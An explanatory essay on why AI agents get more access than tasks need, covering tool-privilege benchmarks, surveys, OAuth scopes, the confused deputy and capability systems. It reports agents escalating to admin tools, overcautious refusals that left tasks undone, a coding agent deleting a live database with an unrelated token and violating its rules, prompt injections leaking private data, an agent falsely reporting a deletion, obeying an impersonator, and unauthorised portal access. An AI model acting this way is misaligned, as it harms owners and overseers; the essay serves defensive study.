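The agent gets five turns. The first call to each of the three ordinary tools fails with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection, but a second call to the same tool works. Yang and colleagues counted the tasks in which an agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models they tested did so in more than 30% of tasks.

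Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the experiment in October 2026 with eight models. They also recorded whether each agent chose a high-privilege tool first, and whether it used one at any point. The table gives the results for the seven models that both teams tested, as percentages of tasks.

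| Model | Used a high-privilege tool too early (Yang and colleagues) | Used one too early (Parkinson and colleagues) | Chose one first (Parkinson) | Used one at any point (Parkinson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 16.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0 | 18.0 | 2.6 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 38.4 | 3.3 | 77.2 |
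| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 56.6 | 8.1 | 70.4 |

Agents rarely started with a high-privilege tool, and most unnecessary use of these tools came after a failure. In Yang and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the failures, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in only 8.1% of tasks.

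The last column is much higher for some models because the main measure stops counting once an agent has tried each ordinary tool. Kimi K2.5 usually tried all three, got an error from each and then used a high-privilege tool. This was unnecessary, since any ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt, but it is less clear whether it was unreasonable. A clerk who saw three systems fail might well try the administrator's console if she had been given access to it. Neither team tested people, so the results can't show whether agents are worse than staff in this respect.

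A low score isn't always a sign of good judgment either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the tasks in Parkinson and colleagues' basic setup. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the high-privilege tools. Many companies would prefer that to an unauthorised database edit, but they would still have to finish the tasks. Llama's results differ greatly between the two studies, and in the rerun it often responded to errors by calling tools that didn't exist. This suggests that small models' scores depend considerably on how researchers run them.

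Parkinson and colleagues then told the agents how powerful each tool was by adding a note to its description with a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10. This halved Qwen3.5-397B's early use of high-privilege tools, from 38.4% to 19.1%. A similar note about response times didn't help, so the agents were responding to the information about privilege. But most of the improvement was only a delay, because the model tried the remaining ordinary tools and then used a high-privilege tool anyway. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and retry failed tools worked better. With both the notes and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%.

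Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce its unnecessary use of high-privilege tools. Yang and colleagues tested one such method on Qwen2.5-7B. The model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of high-privilege tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

These experiments are the best-controlled evidence available, but they are simulations with six interchangeable tools. In real systems, the powerful tool may also be the convenient one. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, includes high-privilege tools that do the work of narrower ones but need fewer inputs. The models tested are also no longer the newest. Parkinson and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, although they used the newer Sonnet 5.5 to draft their privilege notes. The experiments don't measure how much access companies give agents, only how agents use the access they have.

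### Compared with a person in the same job

The most direct comparison with people comes from Teleport, which sells identity software for computer infrastructure. According to its press release, Teleport commissioned interviews with 205 senior infrastructure and security leaders in December 2025. In *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 70% said their AI systems had more access than a human would. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* adds that this includes 19% who said "significantly more".

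It isn't clear what human access Teleport used for the comparison. One Teleport document refers to a human "in the same role", and another refers to the access humans would get for the same task. An agent could have less access than Amara's role allows but still have far more than it needs to match invoices. Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure also includes compliance automation and incident detection. A program that watches every server for intruders has to read records from every server, and there may be no employee with a comparable job.

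Teleport also found that 76% of organizations with over-privileged AI had experienced incidents, compared with 17% of those that applied least privilege. Excess access may explain the difference, but a company that has just had an incident is also more likely to examine its AI systems' permissions and find them excessive. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations.

Whether an agent can exceed its user's access depends largely on how the company connects it. An agent running in the user's own session can't, but one using a shared service account can. In the CSA's survey, 43% of organisations use shared service accounts for agents, though the survey doesn't show how often those agents exceed their users' access. A company could check its own shared agents by comparing each one's permissions with those of everyone allowed to use it.

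### Fewer checks than human accounts

The surveys give plenty of evidence that companies check agents inconsistently. In the CSA's survey, only 22% of organisations applied their access-control rules very consistently to agents. In EMA's, 47% lacked an automated, central inventory of all their agents. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives by another identity-software company, found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were or what they could access.

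None of these figures comes with a matching one for human accounts at the same organisations, and some practices that sound alarming for agents are normal for people. Amara's account, for example, also has broad standing access with periodic reviews. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that only 34.2% of organisations in EMA's survey evaluate an agent's authorisation when it attempts a specific action. Without the equivalent figure for staff, we can't tell whether agents face fewer checks than people.

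Oso quotes one finding that does compare agents with people. CyberArk, a security company, found that 45% of enterprises apply the same privileged-access controls to both. Oso presents this as a danger because agents may need stricter controls, but for those enterprises it is evidence against the claim that agents face fewer checks. The figure doesn't show whether the other 55% use stricter controls for agents, weaker ones or none.

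Some companies may be more cautious with agents than with staff. 24x7's *Cybersecurity Concerns Slow AI Agent Adoption, Report Finds* describes a survey by Apono, which sells access management. In the survey, 98% of respondents said that security and data concerns had slowed their agent projects, added review steps or reduced the projects' scope. That figure combines three different responses, and a delayed launch doesn't mean that anyone will review the agent's permissions a year later. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that companies generally approve agents with little scrutiny.

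## Why agents are given more than their tasks need

Even companies that are nervous about agents can give them too much access, because much of the excess comes from old systems and ordinary habits. Agents inherit their users' permissions. Nobody knows in advance exactly what a task will need, and services often offer only broad permissions. Narrow access takes more work to set up than broad access, and pilot projects tend to keep whatever access they started with. The evidence for these causes is uneven. Anyone can read a mail service's list of scopes, but evidence on how often pilots keep their first credentials seems to be anecdotal.

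### Permissions left over from other jobs

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use its user's permissions. Nobody has to work out which ones it needs, and it can start the same day. But the agent also gets any permissions the user still has from earlier jobs.

In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, head of security at the software company Immuta, describes how employees who change roles or join temporary projects keep their access after the work ends. Suppose Amara used to work in purchasing, and 3,000 of her 12,000 documents are supplier negotiations from that job. She may have forgotten they exist, but her agent's search tool will return any that mention the supplier it is searching for.

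In the CSA's survey, Baron found that 33% of respondents thought agents sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system, 19% thought they often do, and 29% thought they rarely or never do. The question didn't cover whether agents needed all the access they inherited, so the answers show that inheritance is common but not how much excess access it causes.

Inheritance has a good defence: it keeps the agent within Amara's own permissions, and if the company removes the old purchasing files from her account, the agent loses access to them too. Removing those 3,000 documents would help, but the agent would still have access to the 9,000 that Amara needs for her whole job, when it only has to read 60.

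### Nobody has the full list beforehand

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* explains that the usual ways of asking for permission work badly for agents, because an agent often discovers what it needs only while working. An app can ask for everything when the user installs it, but only if its developer knows what it will need. It can also ask each time it needs something new, but an agent might need many pieces of information for one request, and constant interruptions defeat the purpose of automation. Giving the agent broad access at the start avoids both problems.

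How much access a task needs also depends on how the agent does it. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for writing a report. One processes approved records locally, while the other retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The first plan could produce an equally good report with less access, but an administrator who saw only the second might conclude that she had granted no more than the task needed, because the agent used every permission.

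They express the better approach with sets. G is the set of permissions in the current grant, and A(π) is the set that a plan π requires. The agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, meaning that the grant already covers everything the plan requires. If it finds none, it can ask for a specific extension or offer a less complete result. For example, Amara's agent should try to read a blurred invoice with the company's own software before it asks to send the scan elsewhere.

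*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* proposes using software to compute permissions from the task's text, the agent's role and company policy, which could spare the company from guessing. This seems to work for the predictable part of Amara's request, which mentions the invoices, the purchase orders and Ben. But Amara doesn't yet know that one invoice lacks an order number, so her request doesn't mention it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that the boundaries of a task can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead the software to grant more than the user intended. Computing permissions this way can make the first grant much smaller, but the agent will still sometimes need a way to get more.

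### Scopes that cover the whole mailbox

Even when Amara knows exactly what access her agent needs, the service may not offer a permission that matches it. Google documents 14 scopes for Gmail. The table shows the scopes her agent might need if her company used Gmail and Google Drive.

| What the agent has to do | Narrowest suitable scope | What else the scope permits |
|---|---|---|
| Send one summary to Ben | gmail.send | Sending any message to anyone |
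| Find an order number in the body of an old email | gmail.readonly | Reading all her other mail, and her mail settings |
| Read 60 files that Amara has selected | drive.file | Changing those files |
| Find and read a delivery note she didn't select | drive.readonly | Reading every other file in her Drive |

No Gmail scope lets Amara specify which senders or recipients are permitted. A few limit access to when she is using an add-on, a small program that runs inside Gmail, but that doesn't suit an agent that works through 30 invoices by itself.

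Zhou and Zhang describe how a restriction can disappear as a result. A user agrees that an agent may send a particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service validates the credential properly and still accepts a message to Bob. To preserve the user's decision, the credential and its surrounding checks must allow nothing beyond what she approved. Since this credential allows any message to anyone, something else has to check the recipient and the content before the message goes out.

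Some services offer narrow access, so the services are not the only cause. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to request broad access to Drive if their features only involve specific files. With the drive.file scope, Amara can give the agent those 60 files and no others. But she has to know which 60 to select, and if the agent then needs a delivery note she didn't select, it must either interrupt her or already have much broader access.

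People also choose broad credentials when narrow ones exist. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store projects in repositories. An older type of token with the broad "repo" scope lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools. GitHub offers a finer-grained token that would restrict it to reading that repository, but this token would not cover later tasks, which may include changing code to fix a failing build or working in a different repository.

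Sometimes the software that connects an agent to a service requests more access than the user wants to give. In *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a forum thread about the automation tool n8n, a user wanted to grant read-only access to Gmail. Another participant explained that n8n's built-in Gmail login also requested permission to modify and compose mail, and that Google returned an error if the user refused. The suggested solution was to set up a custom credential by hand. This is one person's experience, but someone in a hurry might click "allow" instead.

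### Who pays for narrow access

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people notice missing access sooner than excess access, and this applies to agents too. Developers get quick, clear feedback when they grant an agent too little access, but almost none when they grant it too much.

Setting up access properly also takes time. In the CSA's survey, Baron asked how much engineering effort it takes to implement and maintain authentication or credential handling for a typical agent. Of the respondents, 17% said less than one day, 23% said one to three days, 20% said four to ten days, 7% said more than ten days and 32% were unsure. About 40% of those who gave an estimate put the work at four days or more. Baron suggests that shared accounts and inherited permissions may become practical shortcuts when the work takes several days.

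That is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. Its question also covered the work of getting an agent to log in and handle credentials, which even an agent with far too much access may require. The figures show why a team might reuse an account it already has, but they don't measure how much longer it takes to limit an agent's permissions to what its task needs.

Leaving an agent with more access than it needs can be reasonable when narrowing it would save little. Suppose it would cost $1,000 of a developer's time to narrow the agent's access, and this would reduce the yearly chance of a $200,000 loss from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is $2,000 a year, so the company should do the work. If the possible loss were only $50,000, the expected saving would be $500 a year, and the company might sensibly wait. But even when the work is clearly worthwhile for the company, it may not look worthwhile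 to the developer, whose project pays the $1,000 now while any loss may fall on another department years later.

Services can change these incentives by making broad access harder to get. Google classes gmail.readonly as a restricted scope, so an app that requests it must go through extra verification, and must also pass a security assessment if it stores or transmits the data on servers. This gives developers a reason to ask for less. But the review covers the app and the scopes it requests, so an approved app can still ask a customer for access to their whole mailbox when they want help with one email.

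### Pilots that keep their first credentials

Pilot projects often need to show quick results. Microsoft (2026) warns against giving an agent a broad owner or administrator role to get a pilot moving, then never narrowing the role once the agent works. It also describes how excess access can build up more slowly. A team gives an agent read permission because its first job is only to find problems. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems too, so it adds broader permission than the agent needs and moves on.

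ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* describes a similar pattern, in which a pilot goes into production and its original token stays active. The author works for JumpCloud, which sells access management. Neither article measures how often this happens. The explanation is plausible because nothing forces the team to reduce the agent's access. The agent works, the team has moved on to its next project, and whoever narrows the permissions risks breaking something that people now rely on.

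Broad access can be reasonable during a pilot. If a company doesn't know what its invoice agent will need, it could run the agent on copies of old invoices for a few weeks, then check the logs to see which permissions the agent used. The mistake is failing to narrow the agent's access to those permissions afterward. If the pilot credential expired on a set date, someone would at least have to decide what should replace it.

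### When one agent serves several people

An agent can have more access than its task needs, and a shared agent can also give people more access than they have themselves.

Suppose Amara can read 12,000 documents and her manager, Ben, can read 15,000, with 10,000 documents in common. If one agent serves them both and has all the permissions of both, it can read 12,000 + 15,000 − 10,000 = 17,000 documents. Through the agent, Amara can obtain any of the 5,000 documents that only Ben should see, which might include her colleagues' salaries, and Ben can obtain any of the 2,000 that only Amara should see.

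Worse combinations are possible when an agent holds more than one user's credentials. For example, Amara may release only payments that a colleague has requested. If Ben can request payments, an agent with both their credentials can request a payment as Ben and release it as Amara. Neither could do this alone, and the payment system would record a request and a release by different people, as the rule requires.

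The agent could use only A when Amara asks and only B when Ben asks, which works if no one else sees the answer. In South's example, a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can read salaries because the officer can, so it may reveal them to everyone in the chat. To be safe, an agent in a group chat should use only documents that every member may read. For Amara and Ben, these are the 10,000 documents in A ∩ B. The intersection shrinks as the group grows. If a new colleague with access to 200 documents joins, the agent can use at most those 200.

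*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes a more flexible rule: the agent may reveal a user's private information only to people whom an explicit policy authorises. Ben could then share a particular file with Amara through the agent without giving her access to the rest. Somebody has to write and maintain that policy, though.

An agent can have this kind of excess access even when no one has combined two accounts. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the person who makes an agent can connect it to other services with her own credentials. Microsoft warns that other people who use the agent may then retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. By default, the maker can choose either her own credentials or the user's.

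Administrators can require agents to use the credentials of whoever is using them, but an agent that runs on a schedule will then fail because no user is present to log in. A company that wants its invoices checked every night needs some account for the job, and the maker's account is already available.

### Useful breadth

If Amara could list every document and step in advance, she might as well use a script instead of an agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that agents are valuable because they can adapt as they work, which tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials from the start.

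But an agent can have broad access available without holding it all the time. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes that an agent hold a small baseline of access and request more when it needs it, up to a limit its owner sets beforehand. Each extension is short, and the agent then returns to the baseline. Microsoft recommends much the same arrangement.

The difference in exposure can be large. An agent with permanent access to Amara's 12,000 documents has 288,000 document-hours of access each day. If it instead holds 60 documents for half an hour and a supplier's folder of 200 more for six minutes, the total is 50 document-hours. It could still do the work, and for most of the day anyone who took control of it would find nothing to read. (Document-hours are a crude measure, since one salary file may matter more than 1,000 old invoices.)

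It is uncertain whether agents would use such a system well. In the proposal's worked example, a coding agent asks for write access only when it is ready to make a change and holds it for 6 minutes. If it had asked for everything at the start, it would have held write access for 20 minutes. The researchers made up the example to illustrate the idea, and they say that how well the idea would work in practice is an open question.

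Access on request also requires that requests can be refused. If every request succeeds, an agent that goes astray can still gain access to everything, one request at a time, so the owner's outer limit is important. For Amara's agent, that limit could allow access to delivery notes and old supplier emails but exclude releasing payments, which matching invoices never requires.

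## Why the same permissions are riskier in an agent's hands

An agent that has only Amara's permissions can't reach anything she can't. Her company already trusts her with that access, so the agent seems to add no new risk.

This objection is right about what the agent can reach. But the harm a permission causes also depends on how often its holder misuses it. Suppose a mistaken payment costs the company $10,000. If Amara would make that mistake once in 10,000 working days and her agent would make it once in 1,000, the expected loss rises from $1 a day to $10, although the permission is the same. (I.e., the company would be ten times worse off with identical access rules. The rates are invented.)

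Limiting an assistant to its user's permissions also doesn't stop it from leaking what that user can read. Dataconomy's *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub repositories* (2025) describes a flaw in Copilot Chat, a programming assistant that worked with the permissions of the user who was asking it a question. Hidden text in a proposed code change could make it collect that user's private code for an attacker.

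### How people and agents use the same access

The argument that agents are riskier than people with the same permissions relies on four claimed differences: people, unlike agents, leave most of their access unused, recognise actions outside their job, work slowly, and answer for what they do.

People seem to leave most of their access unused. In Oso's measurements, workers used about 4% of their permissions over 90 days. An agent doing a single task will usually leave even more unused, so the risk depends on when it uses the rest. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, agents rarely began with a high-privilege tool, but many used one after ordinary tools failed. An agent's search tool also covers everything the agent can read, including the 3,000 old purchasing files that Amara may have forgotten. Agents do differ from people in these ways, but the experiments didn't test people, so the size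 of the difference is unknown.

The claim about recognising improper actions is harder to judge. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, argues that a person knows the difference between "production", the live system, and "staging", a copy for testing, while an agent often doesn't. He works for Railway, a cloud hosting company, and wrote this just after an agent had deleted a customer's database there. His opinion is informed, but he offers no measurements. People also miss improper requests. For example, fraudsters have long made money by sending clerks invoices with altered bank details.

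Amara is probably harder to fool than an agent when a request has nothing to do with her job. She would find it odd if an invoice told her to email the company's contracts to someone. Many companies also use the same few language models, so wording that fools one company's agent may fool thousands of others, whereas a fraudster has to fool each clerk separately.

Speed matters most when harm builds up over many actions. If Amara spent a minute on each of her 12,000 documents, reading them all would take 25 eight-hour days, and a colleague might ask what she was doing. An agent that took one second per document would finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Speed matters less for a single destructive command, which a person can run just as quickly, though she may hesitate first. Speed is the easiest of the four differences to remove, because the company can cap how many documents an agent may open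 in an hour.

The fourth argument is about accountability. Amara could lose her job for sending contracts to a stranger, but the agent faces no such penalty. However, the threat of dismissal does little to prevent honest mistakes, and somebody still answers for what the agent does, usually Amara or her employer. That gives her a reason to supervise it, though she can only do so if she can see what it is doing. This seems the weakest of the four arguments, because it is hard to tell how much of people's good behaviour comes from fear of the consequences.

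Even if agents matched people on all four points, a stranger's text could still have controlled how Copilot Chat used someone else's permissions. Programmers faced this problem long before language models existed.

### The confused deputy

In the 1970s, Tymshare rented out time on its computers. Customers could use a shared compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), explains how this compiler destroyed the company's billing records. He calls the account a "nearly true story" because he changed some inessential details.

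The compiler recorded which features of the programming language people used and saved these statistics in a file in a directory called SYSX. For this, Tymshare let the compiler write to any file in SYSX, which also contained the billing file. Customers could separately name a file for the compiler's debugging output, which helped them find errors in their code.

One customer gave the compiler the name of the billing file. The compiler passed this name to the operating system, which checked whether the compiler could write to that file. It could, so the compiler replaced the billing records with debugging output. The customer had no right to change the file, but the operating system had checked only the compiler's permissions.

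Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it ran with authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not keep the two apart. More generally, a confused deputy is a program that misuses authority it holds from one party because another party led it to. The customer didn't need to break into anything or alter the compiler, because naming a file was a normal part of using it.

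Adding checks to the compiler would not have worked well. Blocking debugging output anywhere in SYSX would have stopped people with proper access to that directory who might want it there. Blocking writes only to the billing file would have left out the other sensitive files in SYSX, and programmers would have had to update the compiler whenever Tymshare added another.

Tymshare instead added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. If the compiler opened the debugging file with the customer's authority, the attempt to overwrite the billing records would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files needed protection too. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for whether a program could open a file, it contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

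Hardy also points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct at first but became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in SYSX. Similarly, an agent that reads invoices and produces a table may be harmless until a colleague connects it to the mail system.

### An invoice that carries an instruction

The compiler's permission to write in SYSX is an example of ambient authority. A program has ambient authority when it can act on a resource just by naming the resource and the operation. The system checks what the program's account may do, but the program doesn't have to state which permission it is using or on whose behalf. Most computers work this way, so when Amara opens a spreadsheet program, it can usually read every file she can, including many that have nothing to do with spreadsheets.

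This is convenient, and it does little harm when a program opens only the files its user clicks on. An agent connected to Amara's account has the same kind of authority, but it chooses what to open based partly on what it reads.

Suppose one of Amara's 30 invoices contains a sentence telling whoever processes it to email the company's supplier contracts to an outside address. Text that an agent reads in its material and treats as an instruction is called prompt injection. The language model receives Amara's request and the invoice as one run of text. Developers can label the invoice as material to examine rather than obey, but models sometimes follow instructions in it anyway.

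If the agent follows the sentence, it searches for the contracts. The document system checks Amara's permissions and lets the agent open them because she is allowed to read them. The agent then attaches them to a message, and the mail system sends it because Amara is allowed to write to anyone. The contracts go to a stranger even though both systems followed their rules.

The original objection fails because the agent can give the supplier a great deal of access, even though it gives Amara no more than she already had. The supplier previously couldn't read any of her documents. Now whoever wrote the invoice has some chance of using her permissions without knowing her password.

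An agent is also easier to misdirect than Hardy's compiler. The customer could choose only where the compiler put its output, while the invoice's author can try to influence every step the agent takes, including which tool it uses and what it tells Amara afterwards. But the compiler accepted the billing file's name every time, whereas an agent may ignore the instruction or warn Amara about it. That chance of refusal helps, but a company can't calculate it in advance for every wording an attacker might try.

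Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* gives a useful test for leaks of this kind. An agent is in danger when it has access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Amara's agent meets all three conditions because it can read her documents, processes invoices written by outsiders and can send mail. Removing any one prevents the leak. The easiest to remove is mail to strangers, since the summary only has to reach Ben. But the test covers only leaks. If the agent could edit supplier records, an invoice could lead it to change a bank account number without sending anything out.

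### What a capability system prevents

Hardy's preferred solution was to stop giving programs authority they could use just by naming a file. In a capability system, a program can act on a resource only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is an unforgeable reference to one resource, together with the operations it permits. Holding the capability gives the program permission, so there is no separate list of who may do what.

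In such a system, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have given it one for the debugging file. The compiler would have used the first to write its statistics and the second to write the debugging output. The customer had no capability for the billing file, so it couldn't have passed one on. Typing the file's name wouldn't have let the compiler write to it, because a name doesn't grant permission.

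This also means nobody has to work out whose authority the compiler is using, because each capability came from someone entitled to give it. Hardy reports that Tymshare's successor systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. He wasn't a neutral judge, since he was an architect at Key Logic, which developed one of these systems. He also warned that adding capabilities on top of traditional permissions sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. Amara's company would be adding them this way, because it uses an ordinary mail server and file storage.

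Suppose the company manages it anyway, and her agent starts with 60 capabilities to read the documents and one to send a single message to Ben. The sentence in the invoice can still influence the language model, but the agent cannot open the contracts or write to the outside address, so the company no longer has to rely on the model recognising the trick.

The agent could still misuse permissions it was rightly given. Text in the invoice might lead it to report that a total matches when it doesn't. The agent would have read only permitted documents and sent one permitted message to the right person, but Ben would receive a false summary and might approve an overpayment. Limiting which documents the agent can read wouldn't prevent this, because it needs the invoice to do the job.

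Capabilities also help less if they are broad. A capability to send mail to anyone would let the invoice's author choose the recipient again. Even an agent with several narrow capabilities can still use the wrong one. In Hardy's compiler, a programmer would have decided in advance which capability the code used for statistics and which for debugging output. An agent's language model makes that choice during the task, possibly after reading text that an attacker wrote.

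Another weakness appears when a system represents a capability as text, such as a secret number too long to guess, because anyone who finds a copy can use it. Operating systems built on capabilities avoid this by keeping capabilities in protected memory, where a program can't get one just by reading a file. Web services generally have to send their credentials as text, and in April 2026 an agent found one that someone had left in a file.

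### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment.

The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It needed a token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed every other action in the company's Railway account. One request deleted the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

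The next day, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories and calendars. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered the data, which it also kept in separate disaster backups.

This incident shows the difference between permission and authority. Nobody had decided to let the agent delete databases, but it had permission to read files on a computer, and a powerful token in one of those files gave it the authority to delete everything. There was no attacker, so this wasn't prompt injection, and the agent wasn't a confused deputy.

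The token didn't need permission to delete volumes, which has nothing to do with web domains. Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have avoided granting it. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but he concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

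Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited by where they work. He mentions permissions for particular actions only for outside apps that connect through a separate login process. A token for the live project might therefore still have allowed the agent to delete the live database. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion. So would keeping live credentials off the computer where the agent did its test work.

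PocketOS had also given the agent written rules. When Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands. This explanation may not describe why the agent acted as it did, though Crane calls it a confession. He concludes that instructions to a model are advice, and that the services an agent uses have to enforce the limits. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether the agent's explanation is accurate.

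One such limit already existed, but only on Railway's web dashboard, where deleted volumes stayed recoverable for 48 hours. Deletion through the API was immediate. In Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost*, about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee told another customer that the recovery period didn't apply to API requests. Railway had put the protection where it expected people to make mistakes, so an agent using the API had less protection than a person using the dashboard. A person running a script would have had no recovery period either.

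On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced the same 48-hour recovery period for volumes deleted through the API. An agent with too much access can still delete a volume and interrupt a business, but the volume's owner has two days to get the data back.

### A private file in a public comment

GitHub Agentic Workflows let programmers write instructions in plain language for an agent to follow when something happens in a repository. In July 2026 the security company Noma disclosed a flaw, which it named GitLost, that let an outsider make one of these agents publish private material.

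According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue (a problem report or request). The agent read the issue and replied with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, public and private.

Noma's researchers posted an issue in a public GitHub repository, written to look like a routine request from a sales executive, with an instruction to read a file in a private repository. The agent read the file and posted its contents as a public comment. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the instruction when it appeared alone but complied after a small change in wording. Noma ran the test on its own repositories, so it took no other company's code.

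This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy problem. The outsider could post an issue but couldn't read the private repository. The agent could read it, and the system checked only the agent's permissions. The case also meets all three of Willison's conditions.

The agent didn't need permission to read other repositories. An agent that answers issues in one public repository seldom needs access to private ones, and GitHub doesn't grant that access automatically. According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, someone has to add a personal access token with access to the target repositories. Elsewhere, GitHub's documentation notes that a user creating a token can select specific repositories or all of them. Leaving the private repository out of that selection would have prevented the leak, regardless of what the issue contained.

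A month before the disclosure, GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that workflows could run on a built-in token, so teams don't have to create and store a long-lived one. This removes one common reason to have a broad token available. A team that wants its agent to read several repositories must still create a long-lived token and choose how much it covers.

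The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the flaw has no code fix, and that GitHub had not added the warning Noma suggested for its documentation. "No fix" makes the situation sound worse than it is, because a workflow's owner can stop this particular leak in a few minutes by changing the token. But there may well be no patch that can stop language models from following instructions in an issue.

### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

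In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave a group of agents their own email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a chat service. Each agent had an owner. Over two weeks, 20 researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

The researchers deliberately chose a risky setup. They gave the agents unrestricted use of a command line and ignored the software's advice not to let untrusted people talk to its agents. They also looked for failures without trying to measure how often failures happen. Their cases therefore show what can go wrong, but not how common it is in companies.

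In one case, a researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash that belonged to someone else, and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. After the researcher pressed further and confirmed twice, Ash wiped its own email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall. Ash reported that it had deleted the message, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

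Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, but it did have control over its own email installation, which it didn't need in order to read or send mail. Removing that control would have prevented the damage, and adding a tool for deleting one message would have given Ash a harmless way to do what the researcher asked. Allowing only the owner to order deletions would have been safer still, since the mailbox was his. People who narrow an agent's access should therefore check that it still has an ordinary way to do the job.

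In another case, a researcher claimed to need some lost emails urgently and asked Ash for a list of recent messages. Ash sent him a file with the sender and subject of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked, it also sent the full text of nine of the unrelated ones. Removing Ash's permission to read the mailbox would have made it useless to its owner, but it didn't need permission to use the mailbox on a stranger's behalf. When a non-owner makes a request, the agent should use only what that person may see, which is the limit Tymshare tried to build.

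Another agent, Jarvis, refused when a researcher asked directly for a social security number in one of its owner's emails. When asked for the whole email, it supplied the number along with bank and medical details. Whether Jarvis protected sensitive information evidently depended on the form of the request. The same limit on non-owners would have covered both requests, because it wouldn't have depended on Jarvis noticing what the email contained.

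That limit only works if the agent can identify who is asking. One researcher changed his Discord display name to match the owner's. In the original channel, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID was different and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative control. Better authentication would have stopped him. Ash also had permissions it didn't need, since an agent that answers email doesn't have to rewrite its own instructions or choose its own administrator.

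### Systems the agent had no permission to use

In all these cases, an owner or company could have withheld the agent's access. In other incidents, agents entered systems that nobody had given them access to.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and that its models "took actions we did not intend". The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until 10 September, and its own systems hadn't detected it.

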